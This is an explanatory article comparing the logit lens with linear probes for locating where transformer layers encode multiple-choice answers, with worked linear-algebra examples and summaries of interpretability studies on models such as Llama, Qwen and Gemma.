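# Why the logit lens underestimates what early transformer layers encode about the answer to a question

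## What the logit lens and a linear probe each measure

The logit lens takes the vector at an intermediate layer of a transformer language model, passes it through the model's own output step, and shows which word the model would produce if the computation stopped there. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on vectors from that layer to predict a label, such as the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Researchers use both tools to find the layer at which a model arrives at its answer, but the two often point to different layers. A probe can often identify the correct option at layers where the logit lens gives it no advantage over the wrong ones.

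The logit lens can show no sign of the answer for many layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied it to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters as they answered four-option questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. At every layer, they measured how often the correct letter outscored the other three. For Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, this share jumped from 26%, about what guessing gives, to 87% at layer 25, then changed by one point over the remaining layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it jumped from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32 and ended at 80%. They conclude that the model essentially selects its answer at the layer of the jump. Probe results give reason to doubt that. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. In intermediate layers, the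 probes could already identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer" in the prompt. At the tokens of the answer prefix, the probes stayed weak until later layers. The jump may therefore mark the layer at which the choice becomes available as a letter at the end of the prompt, rather than the layer at which the model makes the choice.

### From prompt to logits

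A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one token position take in material from earlier positions, never from later ones, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position alone. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update, F, and adds it:

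```
h_l = h_(l-1) + F_l
```

Here h_l is the vector at one position after layer l. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it computes nothing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

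After the last layer, L, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

```
logits = W_U · norm(h_L)
```

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard size. W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries, so W_U is a 50,257 by 1,600 matrix.

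### The output step applied early

The residual stream vector has the same length after every layer, so nothing stops a researcher from feeding an earlier one to the output step. That is the whole of the logit lens:

```
logit lens at layer l = W_U · norm(h_l)
```

The final vector h_L equals h_l plus all the updates from layer l+1 to layer L. The logit lens keeps h_l and sets the later updates to zero, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes it. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a lens reading as the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream. In an ordinary run, later layers add a good deal more, and what they add depends on h_l. A vector at layer 12 might hold the answer in a form that layer 20 will convert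 into a letter, and the lens leaves out that conversion.

This is sometimes what a researcher wants to measure. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens rather than a trained alternative because it examines how close each layer's vector comes to one from which the answer can be read off directly. But a low reading does not mean that the answer is absent from the vector.

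The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post, though a commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT that had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The results on the 48-layer GPT-2 were surprisingly legible. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right kind, and by the middle of the network the eventual output usually ranked high. Nostalgebraist suggests that because each layer only adds to the vector, and training favours many small changes over a few large ones, there is little pressure to switch to a different internal code between layers, although the architecture allows it.

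In an example from the same post, GPT-2 reads a text that uses the word "plasma" once and then repeats the phrase leading up to it. GPT-2 correctly predicts a second "plasma", but the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word before those layers. That record may have been at the position of the first "plasma" rather than in the vector under the lens, so the example does not prove that the lens missed anything. The post does warn that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

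The logit lens did not give readable results for every model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family, and Belrose and colleagues later found the same problem in BLOOM and a small OPT model. In 2025 *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* described the lens's unfaithfulness on early layers as well established.

### A classifier trained on the same vector

Linear probes are older than the logit lens and come from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and likened the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Each one computes

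```
softmax(W · h_l + b)
```

where W has one row per label and b is a list of constants. To build a probe for multiple-choice questions, a researcher runs the language model on many questions with known answers and stores the vector from one layer and one token position each time. An optimiser then adjusts W and b until the probe predicts the answers as well as it can; the language model's own weights stay as they were. The probe's score is its accuracy on questions left out of the training. Without such a test the number would mean little, since a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise its examples. Every layer gets its own probe, and the result is a curve of accuracy against depth. In Alain and Bengio's tests on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed.

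To rank the letters A to D, the logit lens uses four rows of W_U, and a probe for four options uses four rows of its own. With GPT-2's vectors, each set of rows contains 6,400 numbers, and the probe adds four constants. In models such as Qwen3, norm divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a fixed factor. The division scales all four logits in the same proportion, so it cannot change their order. In these models, the lens therefore chooses among the letters exactly as a linear classifier would, but with weights that suit the final layer rather than the layer under study.

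Some linear probe can always match the lens, and with enough training data a fitted probe should normally do at least as well. Part of the probe's lead therefore follows from how the two methods are defined. To interpret the lead, we need to know how large it is, at which layers it appears, and whether the extra accuracy is related to how the model works.

### Where each tool reads

The prompt below follows the format that Wong and colleagues used for their experiments.

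```
Question: Which of these animals lays eggs?
Options:
(A) dog
(B) horse
(C) hen
(D) cow       <- line break after the last option: probe
Answer: (     <- last token, the answer position: logit lens and probe
```

If the correct answer to a four-option question is "C", the model should continue with that letter. At each layer, the logit lens compares the logits of the four option letters at the answer position. Studies differ in how strictly they score the result. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank only the option letters against each other, so guessing yields 25% accuracy. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which uses prompts such as "2 + 5 =", counts a success only when the correct token has the highest logit in the entire vocabulary. A layer can fail this stricter test even when the logit for "C" is well above those of the other three letters.

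A probe is more flexible than the logit lens because the researcher chooses both the position to read from and the label to predict. Wong and colleagues trained their probes on 90% of the 2,365 four-option school science questions in ARC-Easy and tested them on the remaining 10%. They took vectors from the line break after the last option and from the tokens of "Answer: (". The label needs care because "the third option is correct" and "the letter to produce is C" are different facts, even though they always coincide when the options are lettered in the usual order. The unembedding matrix can turn only the letter into the required output.

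Comparing the two tools is fair only if both read the same vector. At the answer position, the residual stream starts as just the vector for an opening bracket, and attention has to bring in everything about hens and eggs from earlier in the prompt. If a probe succeeds at the line break while the lens fails at the bracket, attention may not have moved the answer to the bracket yet. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of counting, avoids this problem by applying the lens to the same averaged vector that its probes read.

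### Four meanings of "encodes the answer"

In its weakest sense, "the layer encodes the answer" means that the answer can be computed from the layer's contents by a procedure of any complexity. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing cannot add information about a label that the input lacked. They illustrate its limits with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person on the savannah in time. In this weakest sense, the first layer, taken over all token positions, encodes the answer to every question the model can answer, because the rest of the network computes the answer from it, so this sense cannot be used to measure progress through the layers.

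In a more demanding sense, a layer encodes the answer if the answer is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can predict it on questions outside the probe's training set. This measures how easily the answer can be read from the layer's vector. A probe may fail even when the vector contains the answer, because the classifier may be too simple, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A probe can also succeed when the answer doesn't matter to the model, since the vector may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

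The logit lens tests more narrowly whether the answer can be decoded through W_U. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), which uses the lens to study how models handle misleading examples, argues that a high lens score is more meaningful than a high probe score, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction from which the model later decodes its output, while a high probe score shows only that the answer could be decoded. A probe may indeed find a direction that no part of the model uses. But every layer between the one being tested and W_U reads the residual stream through its own matrices, and can get the answer from directions to which W_U barely responds. So although a high lens score is good evidence about the form in which the answer is encoded, a low score is poor evidence that the answer is absent.

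Finally, "encodes" can mean that the model uses the information. Neither tool tests this, because both read the model's activations without changing them. The usual test is activation patching, in which a researcher copies a vector from one run of the model into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If replacing one of its vectors with one from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the completion to "Paris", the copied vector carried information that the model uses. Patching may have no effect even when both the probe and the lens find the answer, for instance if a later layer overwrites it.

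The dispute over early layers is about the gap between what a linear probe can decode and what can be read through W_U. That gap is easy to overstate because most lens results record only the top-ranked token. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) illustrate this with a two-answer example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1, the first logit is always 0, and the second is −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model then picks the first answer every time. A probe on the vector that produces these logits would get every question right, but so would anyone who looked at the second logit.

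They also tried this on a real model, using prompts that assign tasks to names and then ask for the task of one name. On trials that gpt-oss-20B got wrong, a probe still found the right task 73% of the time, which looks like information lost on the way to the output. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, they trained one classifier on the final vector and another on the logits of the 25 candidate tasks. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the classifiers were right 14% and 18% of the time, with no detectable advantage for the vector. Both figures are close to the one in six expected from guessing among the tasks in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the logits retain. Still, at any layer, a lens accuracy of 25% shows only that the right letter scores highest no more often than chance, and the four scores together may still be enough to identify it.

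## How the unembedding matrix can miss an answer that is present

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) attributes the logit lens's low readings in early layers to a "mismatch with the final unembedding". The lens chooses between two options by comparing two dot products, so only one direction in the layer's vector can affect the choice. If the layer encodes the answer along another direction, the comparison stays the same whichever option is correct, even when a linear probe can read the answer without error.

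### The directions that affect the ranking

Let u_A and u_B be the rows of W_U for the letters "A" and "B". The lens's preference between them is the difference of their logits:

```
logit(A) − logit(B) = u_A · norm(h) − u_B · norm(h)
                    = (u_A − u_B) · norm(h)
```

The lens picks A when the dot product of norm(h) and u_A − u_B is positive, and B when it is negative. The vector norm(h) is the sum of a part along u_A − u_B and a part perpendicular to it. However large the perpendicular part is, and whatever it encodes, it adds zero to the dot product.

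Four options make six pairs, but only three of the differences between their unembedding vectors are independent. For example, u_B − u_C equals (u_A − u_C) minus (u_A − u_B). In general, k options give at most k − 1 independent directions. The vectors in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 entries, so when the lens ranks four letters, at least 4,093 independent directions of the normalised vector do not affect the order.

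A linear probe with four labels also uses at most three directions to rank them, but it learns the directions that best separate the answers at the layer being studied.

A direction that cannot change the order of A to D may still affect other tokens. Qwen3-8B's unembedding matrix has 151,936 rows, and a change along such a direction might raise the logit of "hen" or of a comma. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, a study of small 12-layer models, Oskin (2026) calls a component invisible to the unembedding only if it is orthogonal to every token's row. Real unembedding matrices have few exactly invisible directions, but many that affect the logits only very weakly.

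### A three-dimensional example

Suppose that a model's vectors have three entries and its vocabulary has two tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out normalisation.

```
u_A = (1, 0, 0)
u_B = (0, 1, 0)

early vector when A is correct:  (2, 2,  1)
early vector when B is correct:  (2, 2, −1)
```

The lens gives both letters a logit of 2 on every question, so each has a probability of 50%. A probe with the weights (0, 0, 1) returns 1 whenever A is correct and −1 whenever B is correct.

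Now let a later layer read the third coordinate, z, and add (2z, −2z, 0) to the vector:

```
A correct:  (2, 2,  1) + ( 2, −2, 0) = (4, 0,  1)
B correct:  (2, 2, −1) + (−2,  2, 0) = (0, 4, −1)
```

The correct letter now has a logit of 4 and the other a logit of 0, so the correct letter's probability is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or about 98%. The vector already encoded the answer before this layer, and the layer copied it into the two coordinates that W_U uses. A researcher with only the lens would wrongly conclude that the answer was determined at this layer.

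The example depends on a later layer using z. If none did, the probe would score just as well on the early vector, but the model's final answer would be no better than a guess.

There is good evidence that real models contain vectors whose answer the later layers can use but the unembedding matrix misses. In *SimLens*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept only two vectors from an intermediate layer, one at the start token and one at the last token of the prompt, and ran them through the model's remaining layers. The start token comes before the question and cannot attend to later tokens, so its vector holds nothing about the question. Any correct answer must therefore come from what the last token's vector already contained. On ARC science questions, with 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned for the task, this procedure beat guessing from layer 14 and matched the full model by layer 18.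 The logit lens began to improve only at layer 21. Between layers 18 and 21, then, the vector that the lens was reading already contained the answer in a form that the remaining layers could convert into a letter.

The conversion could also be a rotation rather than an addition. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model in which each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily, which would preserve all the information but make the lens's output meaningless. Oskin tested how much of the late change rotation explains in five trained models. Between layers 8 and 11, where most predictions reach the output, the best-fitting rotation explained 38% of the change. The vectors also grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation cannot cause. In these models, at least, the late layers mostly write the answer as new content, as in the example above.

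### Partial alignment

Few directions in a trained model are exactly at right angles, so a lens direction usually picks up a little of the answer along with a lot of unrelated variation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) treats this as a signal-and-noise problem. The signal is the predicted token's lead over competing tokens, and the noise is any variation in the vector that reduces this lead.

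A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that A and B are correct equally often, and that the answer shifts the vector by +3 or −3 along one direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every direction equally. A classifier that reads along a different direction, at an angle θ to the signal, receives only the fraction cos θ of the shift but the full amount of noise. It is right whenever the noise fails to reverse the sign:

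```
accuracy = Φ(3 · cos θ)
```

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The best probe points in the same direction as the signal, so the cosine between them is 1.

| Cosine between reading direction and signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (best probe) | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 61.8% |
| 0.0156 | 51.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% |

The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is 1/√4096, or 0.0156. A lens direction unrelated to the signal would therefore score about 52%, or about 48% if the cosine were negative. A test of a few hundred questions could not distinguish either score from guessing, although a probe on the same vectors would be almost perfect. To reach 90%, the lens would need a cosine of about 0.43.

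Accuracy depends on the strength of the signal as well as the cosine. If the signal were ±30 instead of ±3, a cosine of 0.1 would be enough for 99.9% accuracy. Measured cosines are small even for information that models do output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* reports values of about 0.1 for such features, roughly eight times the average magnitude for random directions (0.012), and values close to the random level for counts. A cosine of 0.1 gives poor accuracy in the table above, but it can be sufficient if the signal is strong enough. The lens can also improve from one layer to the next because the signal has grown, even if its direction has not changed.

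### A constant preference for one option

The lens can also be biased towards one letter. If vectors at some layer have a large component along u_A − u_B whatever the question, the lens picks A every time. This happens in Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-answer example, where one logit is fixed at 0 and the other is −2 or −1. A probe corrects for this with its constant b, which the lens lacks.

On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a lens that always returns the same letter is right 25% of the time, so its accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a lens that picks at random. Counting how often the lens picks each letter would help, as would subtracting each letter's average logit over many questions before ranking the letters. In the two-answer example, the averages are 0 and −1.5, and subtracting them makes every choice correct.

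Large offsets occur in real models. Belrose and colleagues note that the updates the lens leaves out may have an average far from zero, and that the model can come to rely on this average as a fixed correction. To measure the resulting bias, they averaged the lens's token probabilities over many text positions and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed from each other by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. These figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they do not measure how much the offset favors some answer letters over others in a multiple-choice question.

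### Scoring against the whole vocabulary

The lens may rank the answer options correctly while an unrelated token outranks them all. Suppose that at some layer the correct letter has a logit of 3, the wrong letter has 1, and an unrelated token has 12. A softmax over the two letters alone gives the correct one a probability of 88%. Including the third token lowers that to about 0.01%. Scoring against the whole vocabulary would count this as a failure, and a plot of the correct letter's probability would show a value close to zero.

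The reverse error is also possible. If a later layer raises both letters by 10, to 13 and 11, the correct letter's probability rises from 0.01% to 67%, but its lead over the wrong letter is still 2. The layer has made it likely that the next token will be a letter, but has added nothing about which one. Restricting the comparison to the options avoids both errors, so it is the better test of whether a layer favours the right answer. Full-vocabulary scoring is appropriate for testing whether the model would produce that answer if it stopped at this layer.

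Some published scores are so low that the scoring method must be part of the reason. Ma and colleagues found that direct reading at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B was correct on 0.0% of yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would get about half right, so other tokens must have outranked both, and the score doesn't show which of the two ranked higher. When Ma and colleagues ran the vectors from the same layer through the rest of the network with their two-token method, accuracy was 84.9%.

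The competing token is often the one the model has just read. In "tied" models, which use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, the vector at each position starts out as the unembedding row of the input token, and the residual stream carries it forward. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. In one passage, the lens at the word "musical" returned "musical" itself through layer 20, and "instrument" only from layer 21. Over 1,000 text sequences, the vectors switched from matching the input token to matching the next one at around layer 17. GPT-2 is an exception, as nostalgebraist found that its early readings almost never look like the input. The most common tokens also compete with the answer, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that they dominate early readings even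 after a trained correction.

The same problem can affect a model's actual output. On a counting task, Qwen3-8B's top token was the right digit 0.0% of the time, but its top-ranked digit was right 13.7% of the time when *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* compared only the nine digits. This is partly because longer rows in W_U give larger logits, and the digit rows are shorter than average (1.46 against 1.64). In a separate test, where accuracy among digits alone was 26.8%, making the digit rows two or three times longer without changing their directions raised full-vocabulary accuracy from 0% to about 26.5%. The longer rows let digits outrank other tokens but could not improve the choice among digits, which was still usually wrong.

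### Another form or another position

A researcher who looks for the wrong token will also see no sign of the answer in the lens reading. If option C is "hen", a model might encode "hen" before "C", and comparing only the letters would not show this. The experiments on lettered options examine that possibility in detail. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between scripts, found word pieces in Latin letters in lens readings from the last ten layers. A search for the same words in their native script would have missed them.

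The logit lens can miss even the right word if the word's encoding is nearly orthogonal to its row in W_U. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input vector and its row in W_U are largely orthogonal in models with separate input and output matrices. If attention copies the input vector for "hen" to the end of the prompt, the vector there identifies the word exactly and later layers can detect it, but the lens may score "hen" no higher than many unrelated words.

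A linear probe can also miss an answer that is present. Suppose that A is correct when two coordinates have the same sign and B is correct when their signs differ. In the four cases (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the coordinates determine the answer completely, but no linear classifier gets more than three cases right. To detect answers that need further processing, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* trains a small nonlinear network to adjust the vector before it reaches the unembedding matrix. The "probe gap" is the accuracy this adds to the plain lens. The network can also correct a purely linear mismatch like the one in the three-dimensional example, so a large gap does not imply that the encoding is nonlinear, though the paper interprets it that way.

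The answer may still be at another token position, such as the line break after the last option. A probe at the answer position would then fail too, so the unembedding matrix does not cause the lens's failure there.

### Why training allows the mismatch

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the correct next token more probable. The loss depends on the final logits, so the answer has to be readable through W_U only after the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to align with that matrix. Earlier layers can store information along whatever directions suit later computation.

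The three-dimensional example shows how this works. If the early vector is (x, y, z), the later layer turns it into (x + 2z, y − 2z, z), and the final lead of A over B is

```
(x + 2z) − (y − 2z) = x − y + 4z
```

Raising x by 1 increases the lead by 1, while raising z by 1 increases it by 4. On a question where A is correct, training therefore pushes the early vector hardest along z, the one coordinate that has no effect on the lens. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, give the general formula for the training signal that reaches layer l:

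```
gradient at layer l = M_lᵀ · W_Uᵀ · δ
```

The vector δ is the error in the final logits, M_l is the matrix of rates at which the final vector changes when the vector at layer l changes, and the superscript T denotes a transpose. In the formula, W_U acts only through M_l, which summarises the effect of all the later layers. The best direction for storing the answer at layer l therefore depends on those layers. The Jacobian lens uses an average of such matrices to correct the reading.

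Oskin compared models that differed only in the random seed used for training. After he aligned their output matrices, the models' directions for concepts in earlier layers were about 90° apart, as expected for unrelated directions. Training had produced similar outputs while leaving these internal directions free to differ.

Training intermediate layers to predict the next token can make them more readable through the output matrix. Yin and colleagues split a 1.3-billion-parameter model into four modules and trained each to predict the next token through a copy of the final output matrix. Predictions from the intermediate modules agreed with the model's final prediction 71% to 75% of the time, compared with 16% to 51% for direct readings from intermediate layers of a model with ordinary training. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training target, because each module's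 prediction passed through a small extra network before the output matrix.

A model may also benefit from keeping intermediate results away from the directions that W_U reads. Attention mixes vectors from different positions, and Oskin proposes that this would blur the model's predictions if the vectors already contained them in output form. When he rotated the vectors that attention mixes by 10° towards the output directions, the loss rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. Without mixing across positions, the two rotations raised the loss about equally. He also trained models with a penalty for intermediate lens readings that differed from the final output. At the strongest setting, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 27% to 14%. A different penalty, on the angle between each reading and the final output, left accuracy almost unchanged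 but cut the effective number of dimensions used in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14. These models have only 125 million parameters, so the size of these effects in larger models is unknown.

The late alignment also appears in much larger models. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the logit lens ranked the model's eventual token first at about 1% of text positions, compared with 20% to 35% for a lens with a trained linear correction. Over roughly the last fifth, where updates became up to ten times larger, the uncorrected lens reached 30% to 50%. The early figures come from ordinary text, where many next words are easy to guess from the word before. They show that the lens misses predictions in the earliest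 layers, but not that those layers already hold the answers to questions.

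## Probes for the correct option on analogy questions and standard benchmarks

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi and colleagues study how a transformer matches items that play the same role in two domains, such as the Sun in the solar system and the proton in the atom. They tracked the answer through the layers with the logit lens and trained a linear probe as a check, because the lens can miss information in early layers. In Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open-weight models, the probe's probability for the correct option typically rose in earlier layers than the lens's.

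### Analogies in Gemma 2

Most of their experiments on language models use an abstract puzzle:

```
relation a:     1 → 2     6 → 4
relation b:     1 → 3     6 → 7
counterparts:   1 ~ 6     3 ~ ?
```

The items form two groups, and the tilde links counterparts. In the prompt, each item is written as the letter "e" and a number in angle brackets, and the text ends where the missing number belongs. Item 1 has relation b to item 3, and item 6 has relation b to item 7. Since item 6 is the counterpart of item 1, the counterpart of item 3 must be item 7. Gemma-2-2B gives "7" a probability of 0.74, with "4" next at 0.08. The numbering is irregular because, if the groups were 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, the model could get the answer by adding 3. Without the angle brackets and the letter "e", the probability of "7" falls to 0.09, and "6" is the most likely answer.

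In both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model, the lens's probability for "7" rose rapidly only in the later layers, and it peaked even later when the groups contained more items. Minegishi and colleagues plotted Dirichlet energy alongside the lens readings, and later alongside the probe's. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the vectors of counterpart items, so a falling value means that counterparts, such as items 3 and 7, are moving closer together.

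They also used ordinary-language questions from *E-KAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built from China's civil service exams. Each question gives two or three terms, such as tea, teapot and teacup, and four candidate sets, one of which has the same relations among its terms. A set with passengers, a bus and a taxi is wrong because passengers can change vehicles in either direction, whereas tea only goes from the pot to the cup. Across 868 of these questions, as on the puzzle, Dirichlet energy in Gemma-2-9B fell with depth, and the lens's probability for the correct option then rose in the later layers.

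Minegishi and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of Gemma-2-9B to predict the correct option "for the analogy questions". These are presumably the E-KAR questions, since the puzzle has no options. Both the logit lens and probe readings improved as the energy fell, and the probe's usually improved first.

We would expect this pattern if the lens underestimates the earlier layers, but the evidence is thin. The text gives no layer numbers, so "earlier" could mean one layer or ten. It also doesn't give the probe's accuracy on held-out questions, so the probe may have partly memorised its training examples. It includes no test with control labels, which would show how much the probe can learn by itself, and no causal test of whether the model uses what the probe finds.

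The two probabilities may not be on the same scale either. A probe for four options starts at chance, about 0.25, whereas a lens probability over the whole vocabulary starts near zero. Part of the lens's delay could therefore come from this difference in scoring.

### Where probes succeed on standard benchmarks

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the correct option from the vector at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Accuracy rose through the middle and late layers of all three models on BioMixQA, a set of biomedical questions, and SciQ, a set of science questions. In Qwen, the best probes outscored always choosing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA.

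Questions that need several steps of inference gave a different result. On LogiQA (logic) and MathQA (mathematics), the best probes for Llama and OLMo reached only 29% to 34%, against 24% and 28% for always naming the most common answer. Qwen's probes did somewhat better from about layer 20 of 28, peaking at 46% on LogiQA and 35% on MathQA. Wang and colleagues had used different prompt templates for the two kinds of benchmark, but the difference remained when they ran all four under both templates.

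These experiments did not include the logit lens, so they don't measure how far it lags behind the probes, but they do limit what it could be missing. If a linear probe finds almost no trace of the correct option at any layer, the lens's failure to find it in the same vectors needs no special explanation. The answer might still be present at another position or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

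### A probe for the correct option and a probe for the chosen one

Both of these studies trained their probes on the correct answer, which sometimes differs from the model's own answer. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a separate probe for each. Their knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and their prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. They trained one pair of probes per layer, and both probes in a pair read the same vector, at the last token of the answer prefix. The name "knowledge probe" reflects their interpretation, but the probe measures whether the correct option is linearly decodable.

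Their main experiments tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on eleven sets of questions with three or four options. They presented each question with its options in several orders, so that every position was correct equally often. They also tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that led the model to spread its choices most evenly. These steps make it harder for a probe to succeed just by learning that the answer is often "C".

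The table gives some of the results for Llama. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age, GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge cover science subjects. The probe's lead is its accuracy minus the model's.

| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's lead, in points | Probe and model pick the same option |
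|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| BBQ-Age | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
| GSM8k | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| MMLU STEM | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |

Qwen's probe led by 21.3 points on TruthfulQA and 9.3 on BBQ-Age, and had almost no lead on most of the knowledge benchmarks.

The MMLU STEM result is the most informative for the logit lens. The model is wrong on 45% of these questions, so training a probe on the correct answers should often push it away from the model's choice. Yet the probe picks the same option as the model 91% of the time and is hardly more accurate. On such questions, the probe mostly recovers the model's own choice, even when that choice is wrong. A large gap between probe and lens at a middle layer would then have little to do with correct answers that the model encoded but did not output.

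On BBQ, by contrast, the probe's training may explain part of its lead over Llama. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides what the model has encoded. But the probe, unlike the model, was trained on thousands of labelled BBQ questions and could have learned from them that "undetermined" is often right. Its lead therefore does not show that the model had computed the correct answer to each question.

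On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe for Llama improved steadily across the layers and levelled off in the higher ones. The prediction probe lagged behind it in the earlier layers, then improved more abruptly. In later layers, prediction probes often exceeded 90%. Across the benchmarks, the knowledge probe outperformed the model's output only after the middle layers.

The prediction probe's abrupt rise resembles the jump that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found with the lens at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the two rises coincide, the lens shows fairly accurately at which layer the model's choice appears at the answer position, even if the correct answer is decodable earlier. This is only a possibility, because Park and colleagues do not give the layer of the rise and the benchmarks differ. It would also fit Wong and colleagues' finding that probes at the answer prefix stay weak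 until later layers.

### Moving the model's choice towards the probe's

Park and colleagues then tried to make the models choose the option that the knowledge probe favoured. Their method, KAPPA, changes the residual stream vector at one or more layers while the model is answering. It looks for the smallest change after which the prediction probe would give each option the same logit as the knowledge probe gave it before. The solution is

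```
h' = h + W_pred · (W_predᵀ · W_pred)⁻¹ · (k − p)
```

The knowledge probe computes the logits k from h, and the prediction probe computes the logits p from h. The columns of W_pred are the prediction probe's weight vectors, one per option. The component of h orthogonal to these columns does not change.

Suppose a vector has two entries and a question has two options, A and B. The prediction probe reads the first entry, the knowledge probe reads the second, and each takes a positive number to mean A and a negative number to mean B. The vector (2, −1) then indicates that the model will choose A although B is correct. KAPPA copies the second entry into the first, giving (−1, −1). In the main experiments, Park and colleagues also multiplied k by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed several, which makes the change much larger.

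Changes at six layers raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5% on TruthfulQA, close to the probe's 76.3%, and from 59.9% to 76.8% on BBQ-Age. Qwen2.5 7B gained less on TruthfulQA, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. The method can also lower accuracy, because it follows the probe even when the model is more accurate. On GSM8k, Qwen3-14B was right 63.5% of the time and its probe 56.6%. A change at a single layer cut the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

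These gains are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem. The knowledge probe was trained on the correct answers, and KAPPA writes the probe's output into the vector. Writing the correct answers themselves into the vector would presumably raise accuracy further, even if the model knew none of them. The intervention does show that the prediction probe's directions affect the model's output. It therefore provides the kind of causal test that Minegishi and colleagues lack, but only for the answer the model chooses, not for the correct one.

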